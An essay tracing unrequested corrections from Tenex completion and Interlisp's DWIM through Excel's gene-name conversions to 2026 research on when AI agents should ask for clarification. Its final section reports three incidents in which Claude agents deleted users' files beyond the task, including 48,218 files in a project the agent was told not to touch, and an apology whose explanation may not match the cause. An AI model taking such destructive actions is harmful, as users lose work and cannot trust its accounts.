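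Yale's shell also had less information about each command than TOPS-20 did. In Tenex, only the executive offered the full set of completion and help features, and other programs usually completed only file names. DEC then built the full set into the operating system, so any TOPS-20 program could use it. Unix had nothing similar, and Yale's shell treated whatever followed a command as a file name. Prasad called it "unthinkable" to change every existing Unix program to provide better help.

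Prasad concluded that TOPS-20's style of completion would be mostly a waste of time on Unix. He was reporting what he had seen at one university and gave no counts. He was also too pessimistic about file names, which could be long even when commands were short. Completion on request later became a standard feature of Unix shells, including tcsh, whose T comes from Tenex.

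## What happened when software corrected people without being asked?

Completion only added letters to what a user had typed. While BBN was designing Tenex, one of its programmers, Warren Teitelman, was working on software that replaced the user's letters. In *History of Interlisp*, he traces the idea to 1960, when he was appalled to get an error message pointing out that he had misspelled DIMENSION in a FORTRAN program. He saw no reason for the computer to stop if it could work out which word he meant. Years later, a teletype with sticking keys kept doubling his letters, and he realized that any competent programmer looking over his shoulder would have understood him anyway.

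Teitelman called his program DWIM, for "do what I mean". It became part of BBN's version of the Lisp programming language, which took the name Interlisp after he moved to Xerox in 1972. He dates DWIM to 1970, but Xerox's *1983 Interlisp Reference Manual* puts it in 1968, on the same model of computer that ran the Berkeley system.

### How DWIM chose a correction

DWIM acted only after something had failed. Interlisp normally stopped with an error when a program used a function that didn't exist or a variable that had no value. With DWIM switched on, it first searched for a word the user might have meant. *Automatic Error Correction*, the Interlisp manual's chapter on DWIM, gives the steps.

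1. DWIM chose a list of candidates to suit the error, such as common functions or names the user had recently worked with.
2. It compared the misspelled word with each candidate and counted the disagreements. A doubled letter or a single swap of neighboring letters did not count.
3. It divided the count by the length of the longer word. CONX and CONS disagree on one letter in four, so they are in 75% agreement.
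4. It rejected candidates below a minimum, usually 70%, and took the closest of the rest. If two tied, it made no correction.

DWIM would therefore leave CONZ uncorrected, because CONS and COND, both standard Lisp functions, are equally close to it. But whether there was a tie depended on which names were in the list, as with command completion. Names the user hadn't used for a while dropped off the lists, because searching every name in the system would have been too slow. If the name the user meant was missing, DWIM could choose a similar one instead.

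DWIM also had rules for particular typing mistakes. On many terminals the parentheses shared keys with 8 and 9, so a user who missed the shift key typed a digit instead. In the manual's example, a user writes a short factorial program with five mistakes: two misspelled names, two digits in place of parentheses, and one parenthesis too many. When the user asks for the factorial of 3, DWIM repairs all five and the program prints 6. DWIM also changes the stored program, so the same errors do not come back.

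### When did DWIM ask?

If the mistake was in a command the user had just typed, DWIM usually corrected it without asking. It printed an equals sign and the new word, then continued. For mistakes in a stored program, the user could choose between two modes. In TRUSTING mode, DWIM made most corrections immediately and reported them. In CAUTIOUS mode, the default, it showed each correction and waited for the user to type Y or N.

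If the user typed nothing for a set time, DWIM normally treated that as a yes. Users who wanted more time could press the space bar to stop the timer. Teitelman recalls that people would often start a computation, go for coffee, and come back to find it finished, with several corrections made along the way.

Counting silence as a yes after a time limit is a weak check, because a user who types nothing may agree, may still be reading, or may be away from the terminal. But DWIM handled typed-ahead input well, a problem the Berkeley system had left open. If the user had typed ahead, DWIM rang the terminal's bell several times and set the waiting input aside. It put the input back after the user answered the question, so a Y meant for something else could not approve a correction.

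The Interlisp manual argues that "no harm is done" when DWIM gets a correction wrong, because the program had already failed and the user would have had to step in anyway. The user could interrupt the computation, type UNDO to reverse the change, and make the correction by hand. A footnote concedes that a wrong correction could set off something destructive before the user could interrupt, but says this had not yet happened.

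This is a good argument as long as the user notices the mistake. Someone who returned from coffee to a plausible but wrong answer might not look back through the printout for the line where DWIM had chosen the wrong function. The manual also reports, based on experience with perhaps fifty users, that DWIM "almost never mistakenly corrects an error". It gives no counts, and these were the impressions of people who had put a great deal of work into the program. An early edition of the Jargon File, a dictionary of programmers' slang, calls DWIM very impressive when it works but says "anything can happen" when it doesn't.

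### Did DWIM delete a colleague's files?

The best-known story about DWIM involves the exception in that footnote. According to later editions of the Jargon File, Teitelman added a DWIM feature to the command interpreter at Xerox's research center in Palo Alto. A colleague there typed "delete *$" to clear out old backup files. The editor ended backup file names with a dollar sign, and the asterisk stood for any name. DWIM reported that there were no such files, treated the command as "delete *", and began deleting everything on the disk. The colleague stopped it after losing about half a dozen files.

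The evidence for this story is thin. It does not include the colleague's name or the year. FOLDOC's *DWIM*, an entry in an online dictionary of computing, repeats the story but credits the Jargon File, so it is not an independent source. The Jargon File of June 1990 has an entry for DWIM without the story, so the editors added it later, long after Teitelman had brought DWIM to Xerox. Teitelman's own history does not mention it. The Interlisp-D Reference Manual's *DWIM*, a later edition of the same chapter, still states that no destructive incident had occurred, but it repeats the older manual almost word for word, possibly without anyone having rechecked that sentence. The later manual also describes DWIM in Lisp, whereas the story is about a command interpreter.

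The correction also falls short of the manual's usual minimum of 70% agreement. "*$" and "*" disagree on one character in two, so the manual's formula gives them 50%. If the incident happened, the command interpreter must have used a looser rule.

In the story, which may or may not be true, the colleague typed a correct command that should have deleted nothing, and DWIM treated the empty result as a sign of a mistake. This is a different kind of failure from guessing wrong about a misspelled word.

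### How many typing errors could a program correct?

A study of an electronic mail program provides the numbers that are missing for DWIM. Ivor Durham, David Lamb and James Saxe of Carnegie-Mellon University published it in 1983 as *Spelling Correction in User Interfaces*. Clark (1985), in *A Possible Alternative to Min-Matching for System Define Keywords and Aliases*, passed it on to colleagues who were setting standards for telescope controls. ("Min-matching" is accepting any abbreviation long enough to identify a word.)

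The mail program, RdMail, had several hundred users, who typed commands made up of keywords. Durham and colleagues added a spelling corrector that ran when a typed word was not in the program's list of keywords. It assumed that the user had made exactly one error: swapping two neighboring letters, typing one wrong letter, adding one, or leaving one out. For each keyword, it found the first place where the typed word differed and tested whether one of those errors would explain the difference. It matched "hlep" to Help, for example, because the only difference was that the middle two letters were swapped. The typed word only had to match the beginning of the keyword, because users could abbreviate.

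The corrector had trouble with short words. Almost any two-letter input is one wrong letter away from some two-letter command, and when the researchers tried including such matches, users complained about long lists of unexpected choices. If a user types "de" instead of "ed", for Edit, RdMail treats "de" as an abbreviation and offers DeAllocate, Debug, DeClassify and Delete. Edit is not on the list, and RdMail won't accept it as an answer.

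The trial lasted 41 days and covered 23,361 sessions and 455,811 keywords. RdMail failed to identify 2,527 of the keywords, or about one in 180. The corrector helped users fix 27% of these errors. Users accepted a spelling correction for 16% of the errors, and for the other 11% they had typed an ambiguous abbreviation and picked the right command from a list. The corrector used about half a second of computer time a day.

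A spelling corrector could not have fixed many of the remaining 73% of errors. Users had forgotten a command, used it in the wrong place, or typed a stray number or punctuation mark. One user misspelled Put 28 times in a row, apparently to see what RdMail would do. The largest source of stray characters was a timing problem. Users could pause the output by typing control-S, but on a busy machine the output did not stop immediately. Durham and colleagues believe that people then pressed the keys again, and the operating system passed the second control-S to RdMail as if it were part of a command. This accounted for 181 errors, or 7% of the total. RdMail read a command only after the user had finished it, so it did not cause overtyping, but slow responses still led people to type something that the program misread.

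The study does not show how often the corrector would have been wrong acting alone, because RdMail made users confirm every correction during the trial. Users accepted a correction in 66% of the cases where RdMail offered any, and turned down roughly 200 offers. Some of those were probably good corrections that people refused by accident, and in others RdMail had offered several words, so a program acting alone would have had no single correction to make. Still, the figure shows that a match was far from certain to be right, even in a program with a short list of commands.

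### Help and Overwrite

RdMail's designers did not think a single match made a correction safe. In an example they invented, a user types "overwite". The only matching command is Overwrite, which permanently removes deleted messages. But the user meant to type "dover wite", which would have printed a file called WITE on a printer called Dover. The user left out both the first letter and the space, so it was wrong to assume exactly one error.

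Asking first might not have saved the messages. RdMail's users habitually pressed return to accept whatever answer the program suggested. If it had asked whether they meant Overwrite and suggested "yes", they might have pressed return without reading the question. Durham and colleagues therefore made "no" the suggested answer for every spelling correction, even harmless ones such as Help, so that the return key always meant the same thing. They accepted that someone who typed "hlep" would have to type Y to get help.

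Outside the trial, RdMail corrected its main commands without asking and printed a line to say so. This was reasonable because those commands either could be reversed or had their own confirmation step. RdMail asked before correcting the name of another program the user wanted to run, since the wrong program might delete files.

### When a gene became a date

DWIM in Lisp and the corrector in RdMail both acted on input that the system could not use. Spreadsheets change even valid input. For years, SEPT2 was the standard symbol for the human gene for the protein septin 2. When someone types or imports SEPT2 into Microsoft Excel, the program interprets it as the second of September, displays 2-Sep, and stores the date as a number without keeping the original text.

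Zeeberg and colleagues warned biologists about this in *Mistaken Identifiers* (2004). They had found that Excel also turned DEC1, a gene linked to cancer of the esophagus, into a date, and read laboratory identifiers such as 2310009E13 as numbers in scientific notation. MARCH1 and MARC1 were different genes, but Excel turns both into 1-Mar, so a reader who finds that date in a list cannot tell which gene it replaced.

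The warning had little effect. *Gene name errors are widespread in the scientific literature* (Ziemann, Eren and El-Osta, 2016) examined the Excel files that accompanied papers in 18 journals between 2005 and 2015. Of the 3,597 papers with lists of genes, 704, or about one in five, had at least one converted name. *Gene name errors* (Abeysooriya and colleagues, 2021) found converted names in 3,436 of 11,117 papers from 2014 to 2020, or 31%. The second search also detected dates that had turned into five-digit numbers, the form in which Excel stores them, which the first search had missed, so the higher figure does not mean that biologists had become more careless.

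Both surveys count papers with at least one altered name, and most of the lists are long. The surveys do not show how many conclusions were wrong as a result. Some authors may have finished their analysis with the correct names and used Excel only to prepare a table for publication, but anyone who later reused that table would have started with the wrong names.

The committee that names human genes eventually changed the symbols that Excel converted to dates, as Bruford and colleagues describe in *Guidelines for human gene nomenclature* (2020). SEPT2 became SEPTIN2, and MARCH1 became MARCHF1. In 2023, after these changes, Microsoft added settings that let users turn off several kinds of automatic conversion, including the one that turns letters and digits into dates. Conversion is still on by default, which suits the many people who type 2-Sep because they want a date they can sort by or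 count days from. The settings don't restore names in files that Excel has already converted.

### Why a silent change travels further

Suppose a biologist misspells the gene SEPT2 as SETP2. The next program to read the list may report an unknown gene, which shows the biologist which word to fix. If Excel has turned SEPT2 into a date, the program may also report an unknown gene, but many programs skip entries they don't recognize, and the gene then drops out of the analysis unnoticed. The biologist has less reason to check, because they typed the name correctly. By the time a colleague finds 2-Sep in a published table, other people may have copied the table, and their copies will still contain the error after the original is corrected.

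A user who sees the change can stop this at the first step. DWIM printed the new word next to the place it had corrected, so a user who was watching could object before relying on the result. An Excel user had to spot one date in a column of perhaps thousands of names, and might never have scrolled down to it.

### Git's range of settings

Git, a program that tracks changes to software, lets users decide how it should respond to a mistyped command. If someone types "git comit", Git looks for commands with similar names and finds "commit". The help.autocorrect setting determines what Git does next.

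| Setting | What Git does with "comit" |
|---|---|
| never | Reports an error and suggests nothing |
| show (the default) | Suggests "commit" and stops |
| prompt | Asks whether to run "commit" |
| a number above 1 | Announces "commit", waits that many tenths of a second, then runs it |
| immediate | Announces "commit" and runs it at once |

Git's default is most like Tenex, since the user has to type something before anything runs. The immediate setting is closer to Berkeley's completion but goes further, because Berkeley's executive still waited for the user to type a period before running most commands. The timed setting works like DWIM's, and it helps only if the delay is long enough for the user to read the message and stop the command. For years, people who set the value to 1, thinking that this meant "on", got a delay of a tenth of a second. In practice the command ran immediately,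 and Git's developers eventually made 1 mean "immediate".

Git corrects only the name of the command. If the user mistypes the name of a branch they want to delete, Git will not pick another one. That makes the faster settings less risky than they sound, though a wrongly chosen command still runs with whatever the user typed after it.

### Which features made errors grow?

This comparison is rough because none of these systems was part of an experiment that changed one feature and held the others fixed. RdMail's corrections to Help and Overwrite come closest to one, since RdMail found and displayed both in the same way. A wrong guess at Help only prints a screenful of text, but a wrong guess at Overwrite destroys the user's messages, which the user can't undo.

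Excel's conversions did damage mainly because users saw no message and had no chance to refuse. The conversions were at least as accurate as DWIM's guesses on the input each was designed for. The damage grew because a mistaken date rule applied to every matching name in a column, and again in the next file. DWIM could also repeat a mistake, because it changed the stored program, and a wrong repair would run each time the program did until someone undid it. But saving the change also made a correct repair more valuable, since the user never had to deal with that error again.

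Most unrequested corrections had none of these problems. Turning "hlep" into Help saves a user from retyping it, and DWIM could save a programmer from returning to a computation that had stopped at the first misspelling. But a correction's safety could depend on safeguards elsewhere in the system. RdMail could correct its main commands without asking only because it asked for confirmation before doing anything irreversible. Some users found these confirmations tiresome and repeatedly asked for a way to turn them off, which RdMail's maintainers provided. Durham and colleagues point out that for users who turned them off, a typing error that the corrector turned into a valid command could do permanent damage.

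## When should a system act, and when should it ask first?

Even if RdMail guessed equally well at Help and Overwrite, it should have treated them differently, because a wrong Overwrite did far more harm. How sure a system needs to be before it acts depends on four quantities:

- p, the chance that its reading of the request is right
- b, the benefit of a right action
- L, the loss from a wrong action
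- c, the cost of asking, such as the user's time and attention

If the system acts at once, the result is worth pb − (1 − p)L on average. If it asks, and the answer settles the matter, it gets the full benefit but pays for the question, which is worth b − c. Acting is better when the first amount is larger than the second, which simplifies to:

(1 − p)(b + L) < c

The left side includes b because a wrong action does harm and also leaves the user without what they wanted.

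Suppose b is 1 and c is 0.5, so asking first gives up half the value of a right action. If L is 9, the system should act only when its chance of being wrong is below 5%. If L is 999, the limit falls to 0.05%, or one error in 2,000. A system that is right 99% of the time should therefore act in the first case and ask in the second.

RdMail's users accepted about 66% of its corrections. If p is that rate and b and c stay the same, RdMail should have acted without asking only if a wrong correction did less than half as much harm as a right one did good. Wrongly guessing Help might do that little harm, but wrongly guessing Overwrite would do more.

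In command completion, the Berkeley executive and Tenex both assumed that a name was right if it was the only match, which amounts to setting p to 1. The left side of the rule is then zero, so no loss is large enough to justify a question. Both systems relied on confirmation to catch the cases where the only match was wrong.

### Horvitz and LookOut

This approach to software assistants goes back to Eric Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999). Researchers were then arguing about whether to build programs that act for the user or better tools for users to operate themselves. Horvitz wanted to combine the two, and he based the decision about when a program should step in on how likely the user was to want its help.

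He began with the choice between acting and doing nothing. If acting gains 1 when the user wants the service and loses 9 when they don't, the program should act only when the probability that they want it is above 9/(1 + 9), or 90%. If the program can also ask, there are two thresholds. When asking loses 0.5, as before, the program should do nothing below 50%, ask between 50% and about 94%, and act above that. The upper threshold is slightly lower than the 95% in the earlier example because a user who doesn't want the service misses no benefit when the program guesses wrong.

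Horvitz applied this to LookOut, an addition to Microsoft's Outlook email and calendar program. When a user opened a message, LookOut estimated the probability that they would want to schedule something. It had learned from about 1,000 messages, half of them about scheduling. Depending on the estimate, it did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment. Users could set the two thresholds between these responses.

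Much of LookOut's design made wrong guesses less disruptive. LookOut left the appointment on the screen for the user to edit and save. If it could not work out the exact time of a meeting, it showed the right week instead. If the user ignored its question, it displayed an apology and disappeared. It therefore treated silence as a no, whereas DWIM normally treated it as a yes.

LookOut also had a manual mode, in which it acted only when the user clicked its icon. The user invoked it explicitly, as with the escape key in Tenex. Clicking the icon or pressing escape makes it almost certain that the user wants help now, but the program may still choose the wrong date or file.

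Horvitz describes LookOut's design in detail but does not report how often it guessed right or whether it saved people time. His account supports the reasoning behind the thresholds more than it supports any particular values for them.

### Where the rule goes wrong

The rule depends on an accurate estimate of p. Suppose a system believes it is right 99% of the time but is right only 90% of the time. With L at 9, it will act, and its gains and losses will cancel out on average, whereas asking would have been worth 0.5 each time. When L is 999, checking the estimate is hard, because a developer would need to see about 6,000 actions without an error to be 95% confident that the error rate was below 0.05%.

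The right reading may also be missing from the system's list. RdMail could have asked the user who meant "dover wite" whether they wanted Overwrite. A "no" would have saved the messages without revealing what the user wanted, though the rule assumes that the answer settles this. An open question, such as "What are you trying to do?", might have worked better, but it takes longer to answer.

Users can give wrong answers too. If q is the chance that asking leads to the right action, the system should act at once when (q − p)(b + L) is less than c. With q at 97% and L at 9, it can tolerate an 8% chance of error instead of 5%, because asking no longer guarantees the right action. With L at 999, asking has an expected value of about −29.5, so the system should neither act nor rely on asking until it has another protection, such as a way to undo the action.

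*PersonaCUABench* (2026) gives some idea of how often this happens. It tests agents that operate a computer for users played by a language model. About 9% of the simulated users' answers conflicted with the task they were supposed to want done. Agents scored 0.14 on average in runs with a conflicting answer and 0.29 in the others, though harder tasks may account for some of this difference. Real people may be more or less reliable than the simulated users.

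The user may also be the wrong source for missing information. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Clarify the User or Verify the World*, examined 19,022 steps in simulated customer-service tasks. When information was missing, it concerned the company's records, rules and systems in 89.1% of cases and the user's wishes in 10.9%. In one of their examples, an airline agent asks a customer for a ticket number that it could have looked up. The agent does need to ask what the customer means by a "later" flight, because no database holds the answer.

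### Acting first and taking corrections

Users can sometimes correct a wrong action easily. If an assistant answers the wrong version of a question, the user can say which one they meant, and L is little more than the time this takes. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, built a system called REVOIR that takes this into account. It works as follows:

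1. A language model proposes several readings of the request and scores how well each fits the conversation.
2. REVOIR drafts possible questions, simulates the user's answers under different readings, and estimates how good its action would be after each answer.
3. It estimates how good its action would be if it acted now. If the user can reply afterwards, it also simulates the correction and a second attempt.
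4. It subtracts the cost of the user's time and asks only if asking comes out ahead.

The researchers first tested REVOIR on questions with several possible meanings. In one version, the conversation ended with the assistant's answer, and in the other, the user could correct it. When corrections were possible, REVOIR asked fewer questions and needed fewer exchanges overall, counting the corrections. The other methods, running on the same small language model, asked more questions and needed more exchanges.

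In a second test, an agent prepared meals in a simulated kitchen for users with unstated preferences, such as wanting non-dairy milk. REVOIR satisfied 56% of new users' preferences when it had examples of other users to learn from. A model trained specifically to ask questions in this setting satisfied 44% and asked roughly five times as many questions. Without the examples, REVOIR did about as well as an agent that always asked, while asking one-eleventh as many questions.

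More reasoning did not reliably produce the same judgment. When the researchers raised the reasoning effort of an ordinary agent running on GPT-5.4-mini above the low setting, it asked very few questions. They think it used the extra effort to improve its answer instead of checking whether it had understood the request.

These results depend on users simulated by language models, and on a system that plans only one question or correction ahead. Mistakes in the first test were also unusually easy to correct, since a wrong answer on a screen does no damage until someone uses it. An agent that has deleted the wrong reports may be unable to restore them, even after a clear correction. The user also has to notice the mistake, which was the weak point of DWIM's repairs.

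### Choosing a useful question

The rule includes a penalty for asking a question but no method for choosing which question to ask. One way to choose is by information gain, which measures how much the answer would tell the system about the user's goal. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) used this measure in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* to train a small language model that asked questions on behalf of a customer-service agent. During training, the model received a reward when an answer raised the probability it assigned to the user's true goal. It received no reward for not asking, and a distracting question could result in a negative reward.

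The researchers trained the model on retail tasks and tested it with five agents on 115 other retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. The model asked an average of 1.2 questions per task and raised the agents' success rate from 23.6% to 27.3%. A larger model without this training asked 2.6 questions per task and lowered the success rate slightly, to 23.0%. So bad questions not only take up the user's time but can also distract the agent with irrelevant answers.

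The gain was modest partly because these agents had other problems. One succeeded on only 18% of tasks even with complete instructions, compared with 15.4% when the instructions were vague and nobody asked anything.

Information gain can also favor questions that don't matter. An agent that asks whether a customer prefers morning or evening flights learns something about the customer, but the answer is useless if only one flight has seats. REVOIR avoids such questions by estimating how much an answer would improve the action. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested a version that used information gain instead. Its answers were nearly as good, but it asked considerably more questions.

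Most of this research uses simulated users, who don't get bored. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) tested a trained assistant on 76 real people. Participants described a picture for an AI image generator to recreate and answered the assistant's questions for as long as they liked. They answered an average of 2.81 questions per picture with the trained assistant and 4.90 with the untrained version, and the trained assistant's pictures were closer to the originals. Although its questions were about 21 words longer, participants finished in about 440 seconds instead of 534.

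### Agents with incomplete instructions

Most benchmarks, the standard tests of AI agents, provide complete instructions. An agent that guesses a missing detail correctly gets the same score as one that asks. Researchers at Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests to AI developers, have built two benchmarks that leave out information.

In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) took existing tasks and removed details about the goal, the limits on how to reach it, the data to use, or the background. They then ran agents on the altered tasks to see whether each gap mattered. The final set has 285 tasks, including some in which agents could reliably fill the gap themselves. The agents could question a simulated user who knew the missing details.

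Asking helped a great deal on the tasks that involved choosing among many software tools. Claude Opus 4.5, which had solved all the original versions, solved 47% of these tasks without the option to ask and 78% with it. GPT-5.2 went from 42% to 74%, but it asked questions in 97% of its attempts. Many of those questions were probably unnecessary, because agents could reliably fill in the missing information without asking in a fifth of these tasks. On programming tasks, Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 11% of its attempts and solved no more tasks than it had without the option.

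Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked fewer questions when told that the user was busy. It asked 266 questions over 300 attempts when its instructions described a user waiting to help, and 124 when they described a busy executive. It also completed less of the work for the busy executive. The agent was adjusting to how much a question would inconvenience the user, much as the rule recommends, though nobody had given it numbers for the rule's other quantities.

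Pu and colleagues found that agents often made a confident wrong assumption when the researchers replaced a detail in a request with a vague phrase such as "the file". When they deleted the detail altogether, agents sometimes noticed that it was missing and asked about it. "Clear out the old reports" carries the risk of a wrong assumption, because "old" only seems to identify which reports are meant.

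The second benchmark, from *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* by Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), has 300 programming and database tasks. Each contains three to five gaps or contradictions that an agent cannot resolve by searching or guessing. One database task, for example, asks for the number of "quick pit stops" without defining "quick". The agent has to resolve every gap or contradiction to pass.

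Many gaps in the instructions become apparent only after the agent starts work. In the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 asked questions about 61% of the gaps when it could explore the database, but only 11% when it had only the instructions. A single round of questions at the start would therefore miss most of what the agent needs to know.

In April 2026, agents did badly on these tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 91% of the database tasks in at least one of three attempts when it had complete information, but only 39% when it had to decide what to ask. GPT-5.3-Codex fell from 86% to 5%, and asked about only 14% of the gaps. Gemini 3.1 Pro asked about 59% of them, but nearly two-thirds of its questions were irrelevant. The benchmark's score for asking combines the share of gaps an agent finds with the share of its questions that are relevant, so an agent can't score well by asking about everything.

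### When is it too late to ask?

An agent that asks before exploring may not know what to ask, but one that waits may already have done the wrong work. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of timing. They chose 84 tasks from LHAW, prevented the agents from asking questions, and supplied the missing detail at a set point in each task, in a message that read as if the user had just remembered it. In more than 6,000 runs, they compared five such points with giving complete instructions at the start and with never giving the detail.

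The table shows the percentage of tasks that agents solved in at least one of three attempts on the two benchmarks with the clearest results. MCP-Atlas contains the software-tool tasks, and SWE-Bench Pro contains the programming tasks.

| Missing detail | Known from start | At 10% | At 30% | At 50% | At 70% | At 90% | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, MCP-Atlas | 80 | 78 | 50 | 44 | 39 | 39 | 40 |
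| Input, MCP-Atlas | 57 | 46 | 36 | 36 | 32 | 25 | 33 |
| Goal, SWE-Bench Pro | 83 | 86 | 81 | 67 | 81 | 71 | 46 |
| Input, SWE-Bench Pro | 83 | 100 | 92 | 79 | 79 | 75 | 63 |

Gulati and colleagues conclude that information about the goal loses nearly all its value after the first 10% of a task, while information about the input, such as which file to use, remains useful until about halfway. They say this is because every step depends on the goal, but only some depend on a particular input.

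The MCP-Atlas results fit this conclusion for goals. Learning the goal 10% of the way through a task raised success by 38 percentage points over never learning it, but learning it at 30% raised success by only 10. The tasks took 6 to 20 actions, so the 10% mark came after one or two. The evidence for input is weaker. The benefit of learning the input had shrunk to three points by the 30% mark, which is too small to mean much with only 28 pairs of tasks and models.

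In the programming tasks, by contrast, learning the goal 90% of the way through still raised success by 25 points, perhaps because an agent can rewrite code more easily than it can reverse a chain of actions in other software. These figures contradict the claim in the paper's abstract that any clarification after the midpoint is worse than none. Asking early is a sensible default, but a question loses its value more slowly when the agent can redo more of the work.

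Studies disagree about how much it helps agents to get a missing constraint, such as a spending limit or cut-off date. On the MCP-Atlas tasks in this experiment, agents did no better with the constraint than without it. In Pu and colleagues' larger set, the option to ask raised Claude Opus 4.5's score from 37% to about 78% when a constraint was missing. *AM-Bench* (2026), another test with incomplete instructions, estimates that clarification would make agents comply with constraints only 4.5 percentage points more often, but would raise completion by about 15 points when the goal was unclear.

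### Do current agents ask too little or too much?

Agents usually ask too little, and many of their questions are poor. In 300 further sessions, Gulati and colleagues let three models decide when to ask. GPT-5.2 asked unusually often, in 52% of its sessions, but it asked late, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. It is unclear how much the delay mattered, because these sessions used office tasks on which the timing of information about the goal had made no measurable difference.

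Newer models do much better on HiL-Bench. In December 2026, the ranking on Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* page listed Muse Wonder 1.0 at 80%, Claude Fable 5.2 at 77% and GPT-6 Astra at 65%. In April, the best score was 24%, for Claude Opus 4.6. Changes to the test may explain part of the rise, since Opus 4.6 is now listed at 38%, but they don't explain most of it.

HiL-Bench tells agents that a knowledgeable person is available and that they should ask when they cannot find something out. This may be why the same models look worse elsewhere. In PersonaCUABench, users left out the most detail when they wanted the agent to find information. GPT-6 Astra asked a clarifying question in 23% of these cases and Claude Opus 5.5 in 12%, and no other model asked in more than 5%. Across all the tasks and models, only 24% of the questions were about something the user had left out.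 More than half were about requirements the user had already stated, so an agent could bother the user and still not learn what it needed to know.

An agent can succeed by guessing, and its success rate may not show this. In *EgoUseBench* (2026), agents choose items on websites for a user whose surroundings they can see. The researchers examined 78 successful runs on tasks with unclear requests. In 69 of them, the agent guessed correctly, picking the item while at least two readings of the request were still possible. The agent received a clarifying answer before picking the item in only three of the 78 runs.

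Training can make agents ask more often. *CLEAT* (2026) describes an agent trained to weigh the value of asking a question. The agent asked for clarification on 86% of vague instructions, but it still misjudged whether to ask in about one in six cases across vague and complete instructions. Pranav M R and colleagues found that their trained assistants stopped asking too soon. In simulations, the assistants recovered 7 to 13 percentage points less of the missing detail when they could decide when to stop than when they had to ask one question for each missing item.

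## Do AI agents fail in the way the Berkeley system did?

AI agents sometimes fail in a similar way, but mostly when they give commands to a computer rather than when they interpret what a person wants. Overtyping happened because the Berkeley executive had moved on to the next field while the user was still typing the previous one. The user's letters would have been right if the system had been in the state the user assumed. An agent makes the same kind of error when it deletes a folder it has mistaken for something else.

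Agents often work with files by sending commands to a shell, a program of the same sort as the Berkeley executive. An agent interprets the user's request and then issues the commands the user would otherwise have typed, and it can make a mistake at either step. Three incidents in 2026, all involving Anthropic's Claude models, show how hard it can be to tell which step went wrong.

### A home directory mistaken for a backup

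In August 2026, a developer asked Claude Opus 5 to make a backup. According to Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev's entire profile directory during routine backup*, the agent concluded that it had put the backup in the wrong place and tried to remove the misplaced copy. It ran rm -rf, a command that deletes a folder and its contents without asking for confirmation. But it named the developer's home directory instead, where Windows keeps a user's documents and settings. The agent then apologized to the developer and called the mistake a typo.

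The agent seems to have been confused by a path, the full name that tells a computer where to find a folder. It was using a Unix-style shell on a Windows machine. Windows writes the location of users' files as C:\Users\, while the shell writes it as /c/Users/. Tom's Hardware suggests that the agent expected the first form, saw the second, and took it for a temporary backup. Both paths lead to the same folder, so when the agent deleted the supposed backup, it deleted the original files.

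If that is what happened, the agent deleted the folder it meant to delete but was wrong about what the folder contained, so the error wasn't a typo. But a typo is also possible. The developer wrote that the agent had created a backup in the wrong directory. If the agent meant to delete /c/Users/sam/backup and left off the last word, the shell would have deleted everything in Sam's user folder. The Berkeley system either completed a name with its end missing or waited for more letters, but a path with its end missing is the valid name of a larger folder.

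The agent's apology doesn't settle the question, because the language model wrote it afterwards and its explanation may not match what led to the command. The only other evidence is one post by an anonymous Reddit user, which describes the loss of an "entire drive", although the command named only the home directory. It is unclear whether the developer recovered any files.

### The links inside the test copy

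In September, a developer was using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to repair software that analyzed historical stock-options data. One task was to rebuild a test environment, a separate copy of the project where mistakes would do no harm. Cross (2026), in *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes*, quotes the developer's instruction: "Only modify the copy, don't touch the original." The agent deleted 48,218 files from the live project in 103 seconds, according to TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*.

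SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* gives the cause. A junction is an entry in a Windows folder that looks like a subfolder but leads to a folder somewhere else. The agent treated junctions as ordinary folders and followed them into the live files. A deletion of this kind works roughly as follows:

1. The agent starts to delete the test copy, one subfolder at a time.
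2. It comes to a junction, which it takes for another subfolder.
3. It empties the subfolder before removing it, as programs normally do when they delete a folder.
4. The files it deletes are in the original project, because that is where the junction leads.

Removing the junction itself would have removed only the link.

Nothing in these reports suggests that the agent misunderstood the request. The developer had already explained what the agent must not touch, and would probably have repeated the same instruction if asked to clarify. The agent needed a fact about the computer, which it could have found by checking for links before deleting anything.

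The developer tracked changes with Git, but SC Media UK reports that the deletion also damaged the repository too badly for anyone to recover earlier versions. Other Reddit users criticized the developer for not keeping a copy on another machine. Tenex's old file versions had a similar weakness, since deleting a file without giving a version number deleted every version.

This incident is no better documented than the one in August. All three articles go back to one Reddit post, which is no longer online, and Cross notes that nobody has independently verified it. The explanation is believable because Windows junctions can cause this problem, but the number of files and the exact wording of the instruction remain unconfirmed.

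### A syllabus deleted over lunch

William Baude, who teaches constitutional law at the University of Chicago, described the third incident under his own name in a post on X on 5 November. According to the Saudi newspaper Al Watan's report on the post, *Claude يحذف منهج أستاذ جامعي* (2026), Baude asked Claude to update the page numbers in an old set of lecture notes and went to lunch. He came back to a message in which Claude admitted deleting files. They included the final version of his fall 2026 syllabus and his constitutional law notes from 2023.

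Claude had not finished the job either. It had found one incorrect reference, involving pages 484 and 485, but had not made the changes. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages* quotes Claude's explanation: "I deleted your files through my own carelessness". Claude suggested restoring the files from Dropbox, which keeps earlier versions, and Baude recovered everything that way.

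The evidence that this deletion happened is good, but there is much less evidence about why. Calling it "carelessness" doesn't identify the step that went wrong. Cross points out that the model and the software connecting it to Baude's files are not public, so the cause could be a misread instruction, a fault in the file-handling software, or access to more files than Baude intended.

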